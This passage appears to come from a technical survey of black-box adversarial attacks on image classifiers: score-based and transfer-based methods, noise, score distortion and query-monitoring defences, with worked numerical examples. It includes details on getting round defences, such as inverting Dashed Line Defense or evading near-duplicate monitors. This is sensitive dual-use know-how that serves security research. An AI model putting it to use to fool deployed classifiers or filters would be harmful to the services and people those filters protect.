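SimBA never uses the same direction twice, and all its directions are perpendicular, so after T steps of size ε the L2 norm of the change is at most √T · ε. The simplest directions each alter one colour value of one pixel. Guo and colleagues also tested SimBA-DCT, a version that uses smooth, wave-like patterns spread over the whole image. On one ImageNet picture, adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the probability of the correct class for 98% of these patterns, compared with 73% of single-pixel changes. The patterns usually save queries, but they may not include the change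 an attacker needs. In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT used a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for SimBA, but it failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while SimBA succeeded on all of them.

SimBA also removed the top three labels from Google Cloud Vision's results for about 70% of 50 images, using at most 5,000 queries per image. At the time, 5,000 queries cost $7.50.

#### Random squares

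Square Attack, introduced by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, makes much larger changes. For an L-infinity budget ε, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering each colour by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, set the change across the whole square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score.
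4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50×50 pixels in a 224×224 image. Almost every pixel value stays at the edge of its permitted range, so the attack uses nearly the whole perturbation budget.

Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters at every position. A 4×4 square fully covers four positions of a 3×3 filter, while a 2×8 rectangle of the same area covers none. Attacks on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, took an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels. The stripes mainly help with easy images, cutting the median from 26 queries to 11. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) applies other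 optimisers to the squares' sizes and positions, and also gets better results than with its earlier search space. Much of the attack's efficiency therefore seems to come from the squares themselves.

#### What the 2017 description missed

Brendel and colleagues described score-based attacks as numerical gradient estimation, which fits ZOO, NES, SPSA and Bandits, but not the whole family. SimBA is a borderline case because it compares two scores, which gives the sign of one slope, but never combines these signs into a gradient. Square Attack makes large jumps and only checks whether they help. The description was too narrow even in 2017, because the score-based attacks listed in the same paper included neural networks trained to generate adversarial examples. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) treats gradient estimation and random search as separate approaches.

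A defence that hides tiny differences between scores can ruin a gradient estimate while still letting an attacker see how a large change to the input affects the scores.

### Query counts under the same conditions

Query counts from different papers are hard to compare. Guo and colleagues ran Bandits with its default settings on ResNet-50 and reported 80.5% success with an average of 5,251 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 93.2% and 939 queries for the same attack on the same architecture. The table below uses only the second group's tests, which cover 1,000 ImageNet images, untargeted attacks and at most 10,000 queries per image. It includes SignHunter, which searches for the gradient's signs by changing whole blocks of the image.

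| Attack on ResNet-50 | Success, L-infinity budget 0.05 | Average queries | Success, L2 budget 5 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 98.6% | 727 | 93.2% | 939 |
| SignHunter | 99.9% | 129 | not tested | not tested |
| SimBA-DCT | not tested | not tested | 87.3% | 582 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 73 | 99.3% | 616 |

The query averages count only successful attacks, so succeeding on harder images raises an attack's average. On the images where all three L2 attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 563. Inception-v3 was harder to attack, and Square Attack's L2 success rate on it was 92.9%.

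These results are for untargeted attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) warns that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks, where far fewer of the possible changes produce the attacker's chosen label.

### Random search on masked models

Square Attack can expose gradient masking that makes other attacks fail. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked, with an L2 budget of 2.5, an MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks. PGD with 100 random starts left 36.0% accuracy, Bandits 32.4% and SimBA 75.8%, but one run of Square Attack left 2.4%. Another MNIST defence, logit squeezing, kept 70.6% accuracy under a single run of PGD and 5.0% under 10,000 restarts. One run of Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 2.6%. Partly for this reason, Square Attack is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

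Square Attack does not need gradients, but it does need scores that respond to its changes, so the paper's claim that masking does not affect it at all is too strong. Suppose a similar search on the two-input classifier starts at (0.7, 0.2) and can switch one input at a time between the ends of its permitted range. Lowering a to 0.3 cuts the probability of class A from 0.846 to 0.622, and raising b to 0.6 then changes the label. On the masked twin, a service that rounds its scores returns 1 after either change alone, so the search rejects both and gets stuck. With only two inputs, a new random start would probably solve the problem, but an image has far too many combinations to try blindly.

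### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use Square Attack as the main baseline. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, it was the best random-search attack, and SignHunter was the best gradient-estimation attack. MCG performed best overall, but it also needs a substitute model.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) introduces an attack called RIBA and compares it with Square Attack. Square Attack succeeded on 99.6% of images on Inception-v3 with an average of 221 queries, and on 99.9% on a vision transformer with an average of 204. RIBA needed more queries on average on ImageNet, but significantly fewer on the 5% of images that were hardest to attack on Inception-v3. It also had a lower median on the transformer, where Square Attack's median was 102, compared with 31 on Inception-v3. The paper suggests that Square Attack's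 starting stripes work less well on transformers, which would fit the original argument about convolutional filters.

*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports 100% success within 3,500 queries and claims to beat earlier attacks by a wide margin. But its results for those attacks come from experiments with a limit of 10,000 queries. It also lists an average of 401 queries for Square Attack on ResNet-50, while the attack's designers measured 73 with the same L-infinity budget. The claim needs to be tested under matched conditions.

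Other attacks use more queries to make smaller or sparser changes. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) matches Square Attack's 100% success on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with much smaller changes, but succeeds less often on ImageNet. The comparison of sizes puts Square Attack at a disadvantage, because it is designed to make changes as large as its limit allows. *GreedyPixel* (2025) alters one pixel at a time and tries all eight ways of raising or lowering its three colours. Against a vision transformer, it succeeded on every image with 1,620 queries, while the rival attack BruSLe succeeded on 98.6% with 1,509.

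Researchers are also changing the shapes that attacks search over. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces the squares with regions that depend on the image's content. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers 1% to 2% of the image with plain rectangles and reports high success with few queries, although people can see the rectangles. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) searches inside an image generator instead. In one demonstration, one of the paper's own methods succeeded in all 100 runs, while simply adding NES to the generator succeeded in only 10, because each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class.

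## Noise, altered scores and query monitoring

A service can hinder score-based attacks by adding noise, altering the scores to mislead the attacker, or refusing to answer when it keeps receiving slightly different copies of the same image.

### Noise and the attacker's step

Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that randomness such as dropout would "severely impede" an attacker's numerical gradient estimates. Suppose the service behind the two-input classifier adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each probability it returns. An attacker at (0.5, 0.4) who measures the slope for a with a step of 0.01 subtracts two noisy probabilities and divides by 0.02, so the estimate has a typical error of

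√2 × 0.05 / 0.02 ≈ 3.5.

The true slope is 0.665, so the estimate has the wrong sign about 43% of the time. Averaging n pairs of queries divides the error by √n, so reducing the error to a third of the slope takes about 250 pairs.

But the attacker can take a larger step. With a step of 0.1, the typical error is only 0.35, and about three pairs are enough. The noise means that an attacker who keeps the small step needs hundreds of times as many queries, while one who switches to the larger step needs about three times as many. The adversarial example at (0.3, 0.6) still exists in both cases.

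Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a defence that adds noise to every input image instead of to the scores. With ν for the size of the noise, μ for the attacker's step and u for a random direction, the attacker's estimate becomes

ĝ = [f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ · u,

where v₁ and v₂ are separate noise draws. Their upper bound on the number of queries the attack needs grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². It is about six times the noise-free bound when the noise equals the step, and about 860 times when the noise is 20 times larger. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that an upper bound gives little insight here. A defender needs a lower bound, which would show that no attack of this kind can do better.

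The experiments support the idea that the ratio matters. On CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed against noise of 0.01 when its step was also 0.01. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, had reported that small noise could neutralise most query-based attacks, but Qin and colleagues say they overestimated the defence by ignoring larger steps. Attackers can't enlarge their steps indefinitely, because the estimates become cruder. On ImageNet, increasing NES's step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

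Noise on the input can also change the label. On the two-input classifier, noise of about 0.06 on each input spreads the probability by roughly 0.05, as in the first example. A correctly classified point with a logit of 0.1 would then get the wrong label about a third of the time. To limit such errors, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned some networks on noisy images, which allowed more noise to be used. They also tuned the attacks' steps and let the attacks average up to ten answers. The table gives the share of images on which each attack failed, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

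| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | NES fails | Square Attack fails | ImageNet: clean accuracy | NES fails | Square Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 1% | 2% | 74.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 5% | 11.6% | 73.0% | 24.5% | 10.1% |
| Noise of 0.05 with fine-tuning | 92.4% | 51.6% | 37.8% | 71.2% | 42.1% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 15.9% |
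| Adversarial training with noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 84.2% | 73.0% | 58.2% | 86.4% | 38.6% |

Noise alone gave little protection against Square Attack, whose large changes are harder to hide, but it was more useful when added to adversarial training. RSE, which adds noise to the input and to every layer, was the closest defence to dropout in these tests. On CIFAR-10, NES failed against RSE on 39.6% of images and Square Attack failed on 24.3%, while clean accuracy was only 84.1%. The 2017 claim therefore holds up reasonably well for an attacker who uses default settings, but poorly for one who adapts.

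Averaging helps some attacks more than others. With a fixed limit of 10,000 queries on ImageNet, averaging ten answers cut Square Attack's failure rate against noise of 0.02 from 35.3% to 17.1%. NES failed slightly more often with averaging because it ran out of queries sooner. But NES used a step of 0.001 in this test, a twentieth of the noise, which made the defence look stronger than it would against an attacker who chose a sensible step.

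### Plateaus and rounded scores

The other part of the 2017 claim was about robust training methods that flatten the scores around each image. Suppose every point within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.4) gets the same probability, 0.668, and the two-input classifier is unchanged elsewhere. With a step of 0.01, an attacker measures a slope of zero. Averaging doesn't help, because the scores contain no noise. A step of 0.15 reaches past the flat region on both sides and gives a slope of 0.658, which is almost correct.

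A model is robust around an input if the plateau there covers the whole perturbation budget and has the correct label everywhere. A narrower plateau delays only attackers whose steps are too small to leave it. Attackers have the most difficulty when the plateau extends to the decision boundary, as in the masked twin with rounded scores.

A service can round its scores to create small plateaus. If it rounds to one decimal place, an attacker who takes steps of 0.01 around the starting point always reads 0.7. With steps of 0.1, the attacker reads 0.7 and 0.6 after raising and lowering a, and 0.6 and 0.7 after raising and lowering b, which is enough to get both directions right.

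The service could also return labels without scores. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, estimate that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, while score-based ones need dozens. They also argue that customers need scores to judge when a model may be wrong, so they looked for scores that would mislead attackers while still being informative to customers.

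### Scores that point the wrong way

*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies the logits by a random positive factor, which never changes the label but makes the reported confidence less reliable. On the two-input classifier, doubling the logit at (0.5, 0.4) raises the probability of class A from 0.67 to 0.80, and halving it gives 0.59. The paper describes this as a trade-off where customers depend on accurate confidence. In principle, an attacker who sees three or more unrounded probabilities can cancel the factor by taking a ratio of logit differences, as the DLR loss does.

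Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) changes the scores systematically instead of randomly. It works on the margin m, the gap between the highest logit and the next highest. The simpler version, AAA-linear, divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each:

shown margin = 2τ⌊m/τ⌋ + τ − m,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. On the two-input classifier with τ = 1, the true margin at (0.5, 0.4) is 0.7 and the attacker sees 0.3. Lowering a to 0.4 cuts the true margin to 0.4, but the shown margin rises to 0.6, so the attacker rejects a good change. Raising a to 0.55 looks like progress, because the shown margin falls to 0.15. The label is correct throughout.

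The real defence uses τ = 6 and also adjusts the scores to bring reported confidence closer to actual accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 2,500 queries, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 0.09% on an undefended network, 67.44% on an adversarially trained one and 80.59% on one with AAA-linear. AAA did not reduce clean accuracy, and it narrowed the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.52% to 2.46%. QueryNet, which trains substitute models on the target's outputs, was a stronger attack and reduced accuracy with AAA to 49.63%.

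Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that AAA doesn't improve worst-case robustness or stop transfer-based and label-only attacks. They also tested simple adaptive attacks. Searching in the opposite direction cut AAA-linear's accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31% after 100 queries. AAA-sine, a second version that replaces the sudden jumps between intervals with a smooth wave, stayed above 76% in the same tests. They argue that real attackers would still struggle to adapt because they would have to use queries to work out what the defender was doing.

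### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues found that AAA-sine was also easy to get around. Each stretch of its curve either rises or falls with the true margin, so that stretch can mislead an attacker who minimises the shown margin or one who maximises it, but not both. Their attack starts by minimising, switches direction after 23 attempts without progress, and keeps alternating. On RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, the attack reduced AAA-sine's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% and AAA-linear's from 79.9% to 17.5%.

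Their own proposal, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), tries to mislead both searches. It cuts each interval into narrow strips that alternate between an upper branch, where the shown margin rises with the true one, and a lower branch, where it falls. For a margin m in the lowest interval, the two branches are

upper: hτ + (1 − h)m,  lower: hτ − hm.

The main experiments use τ = 6, h = 0.3 and strips 0.12 wide. With these settings, a true margin of 4.1 appears as 4.67, 4.0 appears as 0.6, and 3.9 appears as 4.53. An attacker who moves from 4.1 to 4.0 sees a large improvement and then gets stuck, because every smaller margin in the interval appears larger than 0.6. An attacker who maximises the shown margin gets stuck on the upper branch in the same way.

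Fu and colleagues prove two results for a version that picks the branch at random, choosing the upper one with probability p. Both assume that the true margin starts at τ or more and that one step of the attack changes it by less than ε. Under these assumptions, an ordinary minimising search succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋,

even with unlimited queries. For τ = 6, p = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, this is about 1 in 2,000. For ε = 2 it is 1 in 4, so the guarantee is weak against an attack that makes large jumps. The other result says that the alternating attack must change direction at least 2⌊(τ − 2ε)/ε⌋p(1 − p) times on average. With ε = 0.5 that is five times, or about 115 wasted queries, which would hardly stop anyone. The case against the alternating attack therefore rests on the experiments.

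The random version is also easier to beat, which is why Fu and colleagues recommend the fixed strips. An attacker can resubmit an image until both values appear, then use the larger one, which always rises with the true margin. Fu and colleagues calculate that this takes five queries on average when p = 0.5, but the correct figure is three.

They tested the defences on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, using Square Attack with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Besides ordinary and alternating searches, they tried two that sometimes accept a change that appears to set the attack back. The table shows each defence's lowest accuracy across the four searches.

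| Network | No defence | Input noise of 0.02 | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 53.1% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 53.8% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 73.0% | 40.6% | 56.3% | 81.4% |

DLD did best, but the attack that lowered its accuracy most, simulated annealing, was a weak one. Simulated annealing accepts bad changes less and less often as it proceeds. On WideResNet-50, accuracy under this attack was 60.9% with DLD and 58.1% with no defence. Much of DLD's apparent strength may therefore come from the attack's inefficiency. Fu and colleagues call the result a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by switching, but they compared only four attacks.

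None of the four uses the formula itself, which an attacker can invert. In the lowest interval, values on the upper branch are at least 1.8 and those on the lower branch are at most 1.8. The other intervals follow the same pattern, so a shown margin of 0.6 can only come from a true margin of 4.0, and 4.53 can only come from 3.9. Anyone who sees unrounded scores and knows τ and h can recover the true margin and run an ordinary attack without knowing where the strips are. DLD's protection seems to depend on keeping τ and h secret.

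The defence also distorts the scores for honest customers. With these settings, a two-class model that is 99.7% confident (a true margin of 5.9) would report about 51%. A company that can accept such errors might do better to return only labels, which give an attacker less information.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a newer defence that chooses the output probabilities by solving a constrained optimisation problem, to make an attacker's estimated gradient point away from the true one while keeping correct predictions. The paper reports good results against several attacks, including adaptive ones. However, AAA-sine also passed its designers' adaptive tests, so this defence needs testing by other groups.

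### Watching for near-duplicates

Query monitoring looks for signs of an attack in progress without changing the scores. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) observe that most query-based attacks submit long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely do. Their system stores a compact encoding of each image an account submits, computed by a neural network that gives similar-looking images similar encodings. If the average distance between a new image's encoding and the 50 nearest encodings already stored for that account is too small, the service closes the account.

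The query-monitoring system's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10 training images submitted in random order. The number of detections before an attack produces one adversarial example is the number of accounts an attacker would need. The label-only version of NES triggered 6,377 detections and the Boundary Attack 288. The strongest adaptive attack tested disguised its queries and succeeded in 76% of attempts, but it still triggered 97 detections.

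An attacker with many cheap accounts can ignore a ban. Blacklight, by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compares queries from all accounts and rejects suspicious ones instead of banning anyone. It handles each image as follows:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Slide a window of 20 or 50 values along the image and compute a hash, a short scrambled code, for each position. A secret random value goes into every hash, so attackers cannot predict the codes.
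3. Keep 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if more than 25 of them match an earlier fingerprint.

Blacklight usually detected attacks within two to seven queries, though detecting the Boundary Attack took up to 48 on average. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries when the service rejected every flagged image, and Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, the 2019 system detected less than 2% of the individual attack queries, and persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight clears its memory periodically, but if it did so daily, an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years even with the fastest attack.

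Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, later found that adaptive attacks raised the attacker's success rate against recent monitoring systems from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with a practical number of queries.

A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also wrongly flag more customers. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on the detection rate and show how they relate to false alarms. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 1,000 images a day at a service that receives a million. The rate could be far higher for some customers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera,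 which naturally look alike.

### Cost as a security goal

The best argument for all these defences is economic, since a company may not care whether an adversarial example exists if finding one costs more than it is worth. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated this cost for an attacker with a single account who knows exactly when the next query would raise an alarm. If the service remembers the last 10,000 queries, the attacker has to clear its memory before each such query by submitting 10,000 unrelated images. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, one adversarial image would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 without monitoring. That might well deter someone who wants to get a single banned picture past a filter. Storing the encodings would cost the service less than a tenth of a cent per customer each month.

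But such estimates apply only to the best attack known at the time, and a better one can need far fewer queries. In the noise example, changing one setting cut the number of query pairs the attacker needed from 250 to three. The price of an attack also matters less if the attacker can reuse the result. A spammer who spends $1,500 on a message that gets past a filter can send it to millions of people.

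A transfer-based attacker may need to submit only one image, which leaves a monitor nothing to compare it with, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest combining monitoring with a defence against transfer. They also note that an attacker who will accept any mistake doesn't need adversarial examples. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 92% accurate, so about 13 ordinary images would be enough to find an error.

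Making attacks expensive is still a reasonable goal for a company that can limit queries and change its defences quickly, but it isn't the same as robustness. Chen, Huang and colleagues warn that AAA would raise a model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack without changing its worst-case robustness. For defences like these, the number of queries and dollars the best adaptive attack needs is a less misleading measure than robust accuracy.

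## Transfer-based attacks

A transfer-based attacker computes every gradient on a substitute model, so noise, altered scores and masked gradients on the target do not interfere with the computation. But the attack works only if the target makes the same mistake as the substitute. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a 2017 contest, puts the share of adversarial examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

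### Two substitutes for one target

Suppose the target is the two-input classifier z = 3a − 2b, and the attacker has a substitute with the logit 2a − 1.5b. The substitute's weights differ from the target's but have the same signs, so FGSM on the substitute lowers a and raises b. With ε = 0.2, it moves (0.5, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.6), the same point that FGSM on the target produces, so the target's label changes to B, and the masked twin also misclassifies the input.

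A substitute with the logit 2a + 0.5b has the wrong sign for b. FGSM lowers both a and b and ends at (0.3, 0.2), where the target's logit is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the label is still A. The attacker can't always detect this in advance. If the substitute also subtracted 0.9 from its logit, it would label the original input A and the altered one B, so the attack would look successful until the attacker tried it on the target.

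The size of the change also affects transfer. DeepFool's smallest change for the first substitute ends at about (0.37, 0.50), just past that substitute's boundary. The target's logit there is still 0.11, so the target outputs A. Attackers who rely on transfer therefore have good reason to use their whole budget. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers now widely accept that adversarial examples transfer better when the substitute is very confident in the wrong label.

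### Training a substitute on the target's labels

An attacker with plenty of labelled data can train a substitute in the ordinary way. For an attacker without such data, the procedure that Papernot and colleagues used has five steps:

1. Collect a few inputs and choose a network architecture that suits the task.
2. Submit the inputs to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
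4. For each input x with label y, create a new input x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x)), where F_y is the substitute's output for class y and λ is a step size.
5. Add the new inputs to the old ones and repeat from step 2.

Step 4 moves each input in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly, because the target's labels should be most informative along it. Substitutes failed to learn when random noise replaced this step. An improved version alternates λ between positive and negative values. For example, with λ = −0.2, step 4 moves (0.5, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.2), which the substitute 2a + 0.5b − 0.9 labels B. The target labels it A, so the next round of training has to change the substitute.

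The researchers first attacked a digit classifier they had trained through MetaMind's online service. They drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times to get 6,400 inputs for training the substitute. The substitute was evidently useful despite being a much worse classifier than its target. It was only 67.00% accurate on MNIST, compared with 94.97% for the target, but the target mislabelled 78.72% of the FGSM examples built on it with a budget of 0.3. Starting from 150 MNIST images instead raised the substitute's accuracy to 81.20% and the target's error rate on these examples to 84.24%.

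Doubling the inputs soon becomes expensive. From some round σ onwards, the attacker can instead pick κ inputs at random and create new ones only from those. With n starting inputs and ρ rounds, this cuts the number of queries from n · 2^ρ to

n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ).

For 100 starting inputs, ten rounds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, the total is 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) uses the same shortcut and trains both neural networks and logistic regression models as substitutes. After 800 queries, a logistic regression substitute produced examples that fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time.

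All three commercial targets classified MNIST digits, and a budget of 0.3 is large, so these rates are weak evidence about harder tasks. In one comparison of nine substitute architectures, with a budget of 0.4, the transfer rate ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, although Papernot and colleagues conclude that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect. The best substitute had the same architecture as the target, and removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop.

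### Attacking several substitutes at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied transfer between five ImageNet networks, using 100 images that all five classified correctly. Between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples built on one network also fooled another, but a second network gave the target label to at most 4% of the targeted examples.

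Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool one more. Their targeted attack looks for an image x′ that minimises

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ) + λ · d(x, x′).

Here pᵢ is the probability that substitute i gives to the chosen class for x′, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d measures the size of the change. In the experiments, all the weights were equal and λ was 0, so only the step size and the maximum of 100 steps limited the size of the change.

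The two substitutes for the two-input classifier show why averaging helps. At (0.5, 0.4), raising b lowers the first substitute's probability of class A at a rate of 0.36 and raises the second's at a rate of 0.09. An attack on their average therefore raises b, which is the correct direction, and a single signed step of 0.2 again reaches (0.3, 0.6). The average would still give the wrong direction if most of the substitutes' gradients had the wrong sign.

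To test the attack, Liu and colleagues left out each of the five networks in turn, built examples on the other four and tried them on the missing one:

| Network left out | Targeted examples that got the chosen label | Untargeted examples that fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 95% |

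The three ResNets have similar designs, so the attack on any one of them could use two similar models. The results for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are probably a better guide to how the attack would perform on an unfamiliar target. The changes were also large, with a root-mean-square size of about 17 of the 255 brightness steps for untargeted examples and 30 for targeted ones. A budget of 8/255 allows at most 8.

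The same images also worked on Clarifai's commercial service, whose training data and model the researchers did not know. Of the targeted examples built on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the original image, and 18% received labels close to the target label. For examples built on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so the researchers judged closeness by eye.

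The attacker's ensemble should not be confused with the one in ensemble adversarial training, which the defender uses to produce training examples.

### Momentum and random transformations

An attack that runs for many steps on one substitute model can exploit quirks unique to that model. Two common additions to the basic iterative method (BIM) are meant to prevent this.

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running total g of past gradients:

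gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇ₓloss(xₖ) / ‖∇ₓloss(xₖ)‖₁,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)).

The factor μ, often 1, controls how much of the old total carries over. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is −0.4, then 0.1, then −0.4. BIM reverses direction at the second step. With μ = 1, the running totals are −0.4, −0.3 and −0.7, so MI-FGSM keeps lowering the pixel's value. The idea is that directions persisting over many steps are more likely to work on other models.

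The second addition is input diversity, which Cihang Xie and colleagues published in 2019. Before computing each gradient, the attacker may resize the image by a random amount and pad it at a random position. The change then has to work on many versions of the image. These random changes stand in for unknown differences between the substitute and the target, whereas those in expectation over transformation copy a known defence.

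Variation also helps the best transfer-based attacks in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. SIA, which splits the image into blocks and transforms each one differently, did best in untargeted attacks. The Bayesian Attack, which varies the substitute model's weights instead of the image, did best in targeted attacks.

### Why the mistakes carry over

Demontis and colleagues treat the target's loss as roughly linear near the original image. For an L2 budget ε, a transfer attack then raises the target's loss by about

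ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos(φ),

where g is the target's gradient and φ is the angle between it and the substitute's gradient. With full access to the target, the angle is zero and the cosine is 1.

The same formula gives the fall in the two-input classifier's logit z if g is the gradient of z. The cosine is 0.998 for the substitute 2a − 1.5b and 0.67 for 2a + 0.5b. With an L2 budget of 0.2, an attack computed on the first substitute lowers z by 0.72, just enough to flip the label, while one computed on the second lowers it by 0.49. With a budget of 0.3, the second attack would also flip the label, so a larger change can make up for poor alignment.

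#### Different gradients, similar boundaries

The formula seems to conflict with one of Liu and colleagues' results. The cosines between their ImageNet networks' gradients were all close to zero, yet untargeted examples transferred well. Part of the explanation may be that even a small cosine can matter in so many dimensions. For an image with 150,528 values, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.003, so a change with a cosine of 0.03 would be ten times as effective as random noise.

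The gradient at the original image also poorly predicts what happens after a large change. Liu and colleagues moved a picture of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and recorded the labels from five networks. The boundaries of the correctly labelled region nearly coincided for all five, and were much closer to the original image along the gradient than along the random direction. The first wrong label was "orange" for all three ResNets. Farther away, the networks' labels differed, which helps explain why targeted examples transferred poorly.

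VGG-16's correct region also had a small hole close to the original picture, but the other networks' regions did not. An adversarial example inside this hole would fool only VGG-16. This fits the finding that very small changes transferred poorly. However, a map of one picture can't show how common such holes are.

#### Simple substitutes and complex targets

Demontis and colleagues studied how model complexity affects transfer by comparing strongly and weakly regularised versions of the same type of model. Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data, for example by penalising large weights. They found that complex models tend to have larger input gradients, which makes them easier to attack. Complex models usually make worse substitutes than simpler ones, however, because their loss tends to be bumpy in ways that depend on the particular examples in their training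 set, and the attack may climb a bump that the target doesn't have.

They tested this on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, mostly with much smaller models than those used for ImageNet. The Amazon and Google results only partly fit this claim. After 800 queries, logistic regression was a better substitute than a neural network for both services. But Amazon's model was a form of logistic regression, so the substitute's similarity to it could explain that result as well as the substitute's simplicity could. After 6,400 queries, the neural network was the better substitute for Google's model, by 97.17% to 92.05%.

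#### Features that models share

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that separately trained models resemble each other because of the data. Neither alignment nor complexity explains this resemblance. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image x. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. Useful features that fail this test are "non-robust". Models learn to use them in ordinary training because they improve accuracy, and different models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same ones.

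Their main experiment works as follows:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on a whole dataset of such images, then test it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

The training labels look wrong to a person. When the new classes were chosen at random, the new network still reached 63.3% accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. In a harder version, all images from a given class received the same wrong label, so all dogs were labelled as cats, for example. A network that learned from the visible content would then consistently give the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. The tiny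 changes to the images must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images that they had made with a ResNet-50. Ordinary adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. This fits the idea that attacks transfer because models share features, though five architectures are a small sample.

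Some adversarial examples don't depend on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who deliberately constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer. A network trained on them did not learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and uses this connection to build targeted examples that transfer well.

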